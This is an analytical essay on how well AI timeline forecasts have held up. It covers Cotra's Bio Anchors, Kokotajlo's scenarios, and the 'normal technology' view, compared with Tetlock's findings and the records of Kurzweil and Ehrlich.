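For the first step, Cotra used several comparisons with biology. One was based on the computing capacity of a human brain. Another used all the computation in the brains of every animal in evolutionary history, which she put at about 10^45 operations. GPT-3, the largest AI of the time, had taken roughly 10^23 operations to train. She took a weighted average of the resulting estimates.

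For the second step, she estimated the growth of "effective compute", which combines the amount of computation with how efficiently algorithms use it:

growth in effective compute = growth in computation × growth in algorithmic efficiency

In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander compares Cotra's estimates with later data from Epoch AI. He draws on John Crox's 2025 review of Davidson's model, which built on Cotra's. Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. She was fairly close on spending and chip prices, but she expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and they became three times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, that mistake accounts for roughly three-quarters of the error.

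Such errors compound over time, so multiplying effective compute by a trillion takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth but less than 12 at 10.7-fold. On the measure used for *AI 2027*, effective compute grew at about 1.85 times the pace Cotra predicted. Her forecast was therefore too slow by a larger factor than the scenario was too fast, although her figure measures inputs to AI and the scenario's grade mostly measures outputs.

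Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system. The study found that the computation needed to match AlexNet had halved about every 16 months, so efficiency grew 1.7-fold a year. Cotra suspected that progress would be slower on a task nobody could yet measure, so she lowered the rate. Using the study's figure unchanged would have removed about a third of the error in this estimate. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones such as matching AlexNet, because researchers have not yet used up the easy improvements on the hard ones. Cotra had told readers that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

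When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, its forecast for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander takes this as a sign that the method was good and one input made the forecast wrong. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the hard part was estimating how much computation AGI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. Nobody can settle that dispute until AGI exists. Alexander's view that Cotra's anchors were about right depends partly on how near AGI seems today, so the corrected forecast of 2030 can't yet be counted as a success.

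A critic could have seen that the forecast was too confident without having a better estimate of algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, called the model overconfident because it used single fixed numbers instead of ranges for important inputs, such as algorithmic efficiency. Under the model, dates as early as the ones most forecasters now consider likely had less than a 10% chance.

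### Kokotajlo's earlier scenario

Kokotajlo used some of Cotra's trends in *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote it in much the same way as *AI 2027*, by guessing what would happen in one year and then what would follow in the next.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of its predictions.

| Year | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
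|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Of the 35 predictions, 19 were correct, which is a very good record for a detailed story. The exact counts don't mean much, because the grader spent about an hour grading and relied mostly on intuition. The share of correct predictions fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third, as one would expect when each year's predictions build on the last. The grader thought the technical predictions were better than the social ones, and that Kokotajlo had somewhat underestimated what AI would be able to do.

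Kokotajlo went through his essay with Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had predicted that developers would turn from making models bigger to letting them work longer in "bureaucracies", his word for what are now called agent frameworks. He had also named 2026 as the year of the AI assistant and expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots by then. Looking back, he put the actual number in the billions.

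His worst errors concerned events outside the technology itself. He wrongly expected AI propaganda to split the internet into separate systems for different political groups, and he expected new chip factories to open much sooner than they did. Other events came earlier than he predicted. *Introducing AI 2027* notes that the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, though he had predicted 2024, and that AI first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, three years before he expected.

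Stories built from likely steps tend to predict progress too early, but Kokotajlo's essay slightly underestimated adoption and ability, so he evidently doesn't always expect too much. Because the essay stops before any takeoff, its success is evidence that he is good at predicting ordinary progress, but little evidence about whether he is right about an explosion. He also told Collier that he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years.

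### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, and argued that it would transform the economy over decades, because new methods have to become useful products, people have to adopt them, and organisations have to change how they work. Each step takes time, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital, for example, can't hand over its decisions to a new system just because the system did well on a test.

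High test scores therefore don't refute their view, because their predictions are mainly about adoption and work. The record on jobs and growth favours them so far. Todd, who had expected most of the economy to "continue pretty much as normal for a while", found no large effects on GDP or employment by October 2026. Most other forecasters had expected the same.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they did. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026), an opinionated article on a conservative website, reports that Hinton has since admitted his mistake and that AI has made workers more productive without eliminating their jobs.

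Practical tasks also lagged behind mathematics in 2026. Cotra made ten predictions in January and scored them in August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). She thought AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected, with mathematics well ahead. Several systems earned perfect scores at that year's olympiad, but it was unclear whether AI could organise a child's birthday party without help, and it was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests. She noted that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

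AI adoption has been fairly quick. Todd reports that most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. The effects on the economy could still be small. Even if AI halved the time needed for every one of those tasks, and all tasks took equally long, it would save less than 3% of total working time.

However, AI's small effect on the economy so far barely helps us judge between Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasts and Kokotajlo's. His 2021 essay predicted that AI would have no effect on GDP growth in 2026, and the late-2026 section of *AI 2027* has the modest title "AI Takes Some Jobs". The two sides' predictions diverge sharply only once AI takes over AI research.

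Slow adoption is also a weaker obstacle at AI companies than in hospitals, because an AI company can use its own new model as soon as it is ready, without a regulator's permission. METR's evidence suggests that Anthropic's researchers have benefited greatly from doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about most of the economy but wrong about AI development, the industry that matters most for a takeoff.

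Other sceptics made bolder claims and did worse. In a November 2024 talk, the technology critic Ed Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that the big technology companies no longer knew how to grow. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu checked these claims against the companies' accounts. Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and Alphabet's by 15%, and both grew faster in the first half of 2026. These errors don't count against Narayanan and Kapoor, who never claimed that AI was useless or that its makers were finished.

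### Different measures, different winners

No group of forecasters did best on everything.

| Measure | Fast forecasts | Slow forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified in 2025 | Too high, in both *AI 2027* and the survey | No comparable forecast here |
| Hard mathematics | Also too low in Todd's case | Far too low |
| Revenue | Close in 2025, then too low | Too low |
| Public concern about AI | Too high | No comparable forecast here |
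| Jobs and economic growth by 2026 | Too high among some company leaders | About right |

Revenue is the most surprising row, because even *AI 2027* predicted too little. Its forecast for the leading company was only slightly low at the end of 2025. For September 2026, it predicted that the company would be earning $38 billion a year, while Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for frontier companies by the end of the year may have been too high.

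The people who most underestimated AI's sales also overestimated how much it would worry the public. The 2025 survey's median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The actual share was about 0.6%, hardly more than the year before.

The forecasting company FutureSearch studied the *AI 2027* team's models before publication and made its own versions. Its median forecast for a superhuman coder, an AI that can take over coding, was 2032, because it expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention to slow the companies down. In FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (April 2026), one of the company's forecasters called many of the scenario's details "scarily close" to reality but moved the date only to 2031.

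Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasts moved towards FutureSearch's original date during 2025 and then moved away again. If FutureSearch's 2032 means the middle of that year, the halfway point between it and the scenario's March 2027 is November 2029. A superhuman coder that arrives before then will be closer to the scenario's date than to FutureSearch's. If closeness is measured by the ratio of waiting times instead of the difference in years, the dividing line is about the end of 2028.

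## When is "right, but early" a fair defence?

If a superhuman coder arrives in 2029, Kokotajlo and Lifland will be able to say that *AI 2027* was right but early. Forecasters in many fields say this about predictions that failed. It can be true, but it can also be a way of never admitting an error. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found this defence and several like it in a study of political forecasting that ran for almost twenty years.

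### Tetlock's experts

Tetlock followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that they typically had a doctorate and averaged twelve years of experience. A question usually had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or gaining strength at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among the outcomes. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* reported when Tetlock's book came out that he had analysed more than 82,000 predictions by 2003.

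He graded the experts on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is good if, for instance, events that an expert calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Discrimination is good if the expert gives high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. The experts barely beat someone who gave each outcome a one-in-three chance, and they lost to the simple rule of predicting that recent trends will continue.

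Style of thinking best separated good forecasters from bad ones. Tetlock borrowed two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" explain most things with one big idea, while "foxes" combine many small ideas and change their minds more easily. Hedgehogs forecast worse, especially over long periods, and were the main users of three defences. In *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock (2007) gave versions of all three from the argument over the Iraq War. Some experts said that time would prove them right, some that events had almost gone their way, and some that they had made "the right mistake", meaning that it was safer to be wrong in that direction.

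Any of these defences can be correct. A coup may fail because one general loses his nerve, and someone who predicted that it would succeed may have understood the country very well. Tetlock allowed for this by adjusting the scores in the hedgehogs' favour, but no adjustment closed the gap. He also noticed that experts often asked for leniency because their own predictions had nearly come true, but hardly any asked for it on behalf of other people who had predicted the same event.

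These defences affect how much a forecaster learns. Collins reports that after a surprise, foxes changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount probability theory required, and hedgehogs by only 19%. For example, suppose an expert is 80% confident in a theory that gave a regime an 80% chance of falling by 1995, while the rival theory gave it 20%. If the regime survives, her confidence should drop to 50%, but at those rates a fox would stop at about 62% and a hedgehog at about 74%.

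Now suppose she says her theory was never precise about dates and really gave the regime a 60% chance of lasting beyond 1995. On those figures, her confidence should drop only to 75%. She would be entitled to this smaller drop if she had said 60% in advance, but then the regime's fall by 1995 would have doubled the odds on her theory instead of quadrupling them. By changing the figure afterwards, she avoids most of the loss of confidence from her bold forecast, even though she would have claimed the full gain if it had succeeded.

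Tetlock told WNYC Studios that hedgehogs made a disproportionate share of the most far-sighted predictions of the previous fifty years. His example was Winston Churchill, who recognised the danger of Nazi Germany in 1933. But Churchill's success on Germany was a poor guide to his judgement on India. He fiercely opposed Indian self-government and once compared Gandhi to Hitler, because he saw both men as threats to the British Empire.

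### Kurzweil's near misses

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has defended near misses more openly than most forecasters. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he graded 147 predictions about 2009 that he had made in the 1990s. He called 115 correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He called the other 12 "essentially correct", mostly because he expected them to come true within a year or two.

Kurzweil explained this category with a bet he had made against the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Kurzweil bet that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires it to hold a conversation as convincingly as a person. In a film he was making, the computer fails in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kapor wins the money, but Kurzweil asks whose vision of the future was right. He says his critics told him that he was off by decades or centuries, or that it would never happen, not that he was off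 by four years.

This is a good argument against those critics. Someone who expected a computer to pass in 2029 was much closer to 2033 than someone who expected it in 2200. But the argument doesn't make the original prediction correct, and it wouldn't work against a rival who had said 2035.

Outsiders graded Kurzweil much more harshly. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) divided his predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false. A separate group, recruited through the site Youtopia, was harsher still. Armstrong later repeated the exercise for the predictions about 2019, with 34 assessors and 105 statements.

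| Who graded | Year predicted | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 assessors | 2019 | About 24% | About 65% |

Near misses explain little of the gap, since Kurzweil's own figure would still be 78% without the twelve "essentially correct" predictions. Most of the disagreement must be about what the predictions meant and whether they had happened. For example, Kurzweil marked as correct his prediction that most portable computers would have no keyboard, because music players and cameras contain computers and most of them have no keyboard. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment", since even 30% is good for predictions this specific.

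When a technology improves quickly, a forecast that is early by only a few years can still greatly overstate what will exist by the predicted date. Kurzweil had predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009. He later said that he was off by a few years, because IBM was building one that would start work in 2012. A critic called the prediction "wildly, laughably wrong". Both had a point, since the IBM machine was nearly eight times as fast as the fastest computer that existed when Kurzweil defended his prediction.

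If Kurzweil was merely early, his later predictions should follow a pattern. Some people thought his predictions for 2009 had mostly come true by 2019. That fits two patterns, both of which can be tested. If he is always about ten years early, his predictions for 2019 should come true around 2029. If the world instead changes at half the speed he expects, his ten-year forecasts from 1999 would take twenty years and his twenty-year forecasts would take forty, until 2039.

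### The Ehrlich–Simon bet

In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who wrote *The Population Bomb*, bet the economist Julian Simon that resources would become scarcer. According to the environmental scientist Donella Meadows, Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chrome, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and worked out how much of each $200 would buy. Simon would pay the difference if the prices were higher in 1990, after inflation, and Ehrlich would pay if they were lower.

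All five prices fell, and Ehrlich owed Simon $576.07 because the metals had lost almost 58% of their real value. Ehrlich paid but said the bet meant nothing. He added, "I still think the price of those metals will go up eventually", and said he was more worried about the planet's declining capacity to absorb damage.

One decade of metal prices could not settle an argument about the future of humanity, so Ehrlich could reasonably have kept much of his wider view. But no price in 1990, 2000 or 2050 could contradict a prediction that is only meant to come true "eventually". He had also agreed to the test in advance and dismissed it only after losing.

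He later defended another failed prediction in the same way. He had said he would bet that England would not exist in the year 2000. In an interview quoted by Econlib (2015), he said that England had existed in 2000, "but that was only 14 years ago", and that timing meant something "very very different" to an ecologist than to an ordinary person. He may have been thinking in centuries, but then he should not have named the year 2000.

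Ehrlich also compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says that things are going well as he passes the tenth floor. Believers in a fast takeoff could use the same comparison, since they also expect a long period in which little seems wrong. The comparison has some force, because a smooth fall is no evidence that the man won't hit the ground. But anyone who knows the building's height can predict when he will land to within a second or two. A forecaster who uses the comparison should also be able to say roughly when the takeoff will happen.

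### The dispute over *AI 2027*

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that "things seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario." He added that the team's forecasts had been later than 2027 when they published the scenario and were now "a bit longer still", at around 2030 with a lot of uncertainty. After the team released its new model at the end of December, several newspapers reported that he had delayed the end of humanity. Marcus declared the scenario officially postponed and called it a fantasy.

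The newspapers were right that the forecast had moved, though they exaggerated the change by mixing different kinds of figures. They also made Kokotajlo sound much more certain than he was. The business magazine Inc said in its headline that he had predicted AI "would end humanity in 2027". Even in the scenario's worse ending, this happens in 2030, and neither he nor his colleagues were confident of any date.

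The AI Futures Project found another error, which was partly its own fault. Its new website showed a forecast based on Lifland's estimates by default, and journalists attributed the result to Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress. Although a note on the page said whose estimates they were, the group changed the default to Kokotajlo's.

Marcus had good grounds for "postponed" but much weaker grounds for "fantasy", because a delay of two or three years doesn't show that an event will never happen. He had also called Schmidt's mathematics forecast a fantasy, and that forecast came true. If he wanted to show that the reasoning was bad, the faults titotal found in the team's model would have been better evidence than the delay.

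Kokotajlo and Lifland had the better case on what they originally believed, because their medians were already later than 2027 and they had published warnings about their uncertainty. But "a bit longer still" understated how far their forecasts had moved. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was a little over three years away in April 2025 and more than four and a half years away by November. Lifland's median date had slipped by four years.

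The group's own message was also confusing, and it added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword only after the misunderstandings had spread. Lifland told AXRP in August 2026 that the team had tried to write what was most likely, and that people could debate whether this meant "the median or the mode or whatever". Such loose wording is natural in conversation, but it makes it harder to blame journalists for missing the difference between the median and the mode.

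Writing a scenario can mislead the writers as well. Tetlock asked some of his experts for the chance that Canada would break up, and then for the chances of many detailed scenarios in which it did or didn't. The scenarios' probabilities should have added up to 1, but according to Collins they added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among foxes, who could imagine more ways for each thing to happen. Once their answers were rescaled to add up to 1, the foxes forecast no better than hedgehogs. Kokotajlo and Lifland had separate models as a check, but months spent on a vivid story could still have made its dates seem more likely to them.

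### Testing the defence

The defence depends first on whether the forecaster stated the uncertainty beforehand. Kokotajlo and Lifland did, in numbers, though most readers missed it because of the scenario's title. Kurzweil says that his book made predictions for whole decades, which would allow some leeway, but he named the year 2009 in the predictions and decided how much leeway to allow after seeing the results.

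A forecaster who was early should also give a new date or, better, new probabilities. Kokotajlo has repeatedly given both, while Ehrlich gave neither for his metals. A new date is not enough if it keeps moving back, although such a forecast can be honest. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance of happening in each year that it hasn't happened yet will always have a median about six and a half years away. But on a logarithmic score, each year without the event puts her another 0.15 bits behind someone who said it would never happen, or 1.5 bits after ten years.

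Revisions should go in both directions. If a forecaster expects her next revision to lower her probability that the event will happen by a given year, she should lower it now. We can use the AI Futures Project's record of its members' median forecasts for AGI to check whether their revisions went in both directions.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
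| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's forecast had moved even further before 2021. His answers on a forecasting site in 2018 suggest a median of about 2070. Both men moved their forecasts earlier for years, later during 2025, and earlier again in 2026, which people who were only protecting a favourite date would not do.

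Lifland does seem to have had a different weakness, which was reacting too slowly to fast progress. His median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. He has said that in 2021 he discounted short timelines because he thought people interested in AI safety were biased towards them. By 2025 he had moved most of the way to the position Kokotajlo had held since late 2020, which is some credit to Kokotajlo.

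It also matters whether the forecaster was right for the reasons they gave. Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 most teaching and most meetings would be remote. This was false in 2019 and looked true a few months later because of the pandemic. He was early by less than a year, but he deserves almost no credit for the timing, since he had expected better technology to cause the change.

*AI 2027* does moderately well here. Its central reason, that AI would speed up AI research, now has real support from Anthropic. Its reasons for expecting this so soon were weaker, because its original model overstated how much AI would speed up the research. If its predicted date turns out to be right, that will be partly because other errors cancelled this one out.

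A forecaster who asks for leniency should grant it to rivals. Suppose a superhuman coder arrives at the end of 2029. The scenario would be two and three-quarter years early, and FutureSearch's original median of 2032 would be about two and a half years late. An allowance of three years would count both as right, so it would not help anyone choose between them, and applying it only to the early forecast would be unfair.

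### What does a return to 2027 earn?

In November 2026 the forecasters returned to 2027 as the likely year for a Superhuman AI Researcher. If one arrives that year, it would be wrong for them to say they were right all along, because for most of 2026 they were telling people to expect it later.

Graders can deal with this by averaging a forecaster's score over the whole period. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 25% chance for nine months, lowers it to 10% for the next nine, and then raises it to 50% for the last six. If the event comes in 2027, her average log score is −2.25 bits. If she had stayed at 25% until the final rise, she would have scored −1.75, half a bit better. A sceptic who said 5% for the first eighteen months and 50% for the last six would score −3.49, well below her in either case.

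Losing half a bit doesn't make the detour foolish. In 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland found mistakes in their model and saw disappointing results, and they would have been wrong to ignore either. Honest reasoning from the available evidence sometimes leads away from the truth for a while. Someone who had stayed at 2027 by refusing to look at the evidence would score better on this question, but that habit would probably lower their score on later ones.

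The return also can't count as a success yet, because it is a new forecast. It puts a higher probability on 2027 than before, so it will reflect worse on the forecasters if 2027 passes without the event. Until then, it mainly shows that they respond to evidence in either direction. Tetlock's hedgehogs often did not, and some became more confident when events went against them.

### The costs of early and late forecasts

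When people act on a forecast, the best date to prepare for depends on how much harm preparing too early or too late would do, as well as on the probabilities. People who prepare too early waste money and effort and may ignore the next forecast, while those who prepare too late may have no time left.

The forecaster from the earlier examples gives an AI milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 17% in 2028, 13% in 2029 and 5% in each of the ten years after that. A government agency wants to have safety rules and trained staff ready in time. Each year they are ready before the milestone costs $1 million. The table shows the agency's expected cost, in millions of dollars, if each year of being late costs $1 million and if it costs $9 million.

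| Ready for | Late years cost $1 million | Late years cost $9 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 2028 | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| 2029 | 3.3 | 7.9 |
| 2033 | 3.9 | 26.9 |

With equal costs, the agency should aim for 2029, the forecaster's median. When being late is nine times as bad, it should aim for 2027, even though she thinks there is an 80% chance that the milestone will come later. In general, with costs that rise steadily like these, the agency should be ready by the date at which the chance that the milestone has arrived reaches

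cost of an early year / (cost of an early year + cost of a late year)

Here that is 1/10, and 2027 is the first year by which the chance is at least that high.

This sensible version of "I made the right mistake" can justify preparing for 2027, but not saying that 2027 is likely. The agency needs the forecaster's real estimate of 20% to do the calculation. If she inflates it to 60% to make people careful, and the agency then applies its own safety margin, the agency counts the same danger twice.

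Exaggeration also damages her credibility. If she publicly promises the milestone by the end of 2027, there is an 80% chance she will be wrong, compared with 50% if she promises it by the end of 2029. Suppose the agency ignores her next warning if she is wrong. In the $9 million case, preparing for 2027 saves $3.7 million on average, so promising 2029 would be better only if being ignored did more than about $12 million of harm. But she doesn't have to promise either date. She can say there is a one-in-five chance of the milestone by the end of 2027, and that this is enough reason to prepare.

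Acting early isn't always the safer choice. Tetlock's example of the "right mistake" was overestimating a country's weapons of mass destruction, and a government that acts on that overestimate may start a war. Timing can matter just as much in business. Kurzweil, who asked for leniency about his own dates, also wrote that most inventions fail because they appear before the things they depend on are ready or after the opportunity has gone.

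Revising a forecast can also do harm, especially when preparation takes years. Suppose an agency read in January 2026 that the forecasters now expected AGI around 2030, and put off a two-year programme because there seemed to be plenty of time. If it changed its mind in November and started at once, it would finish in November 2028, ten months later than if it had started in January.
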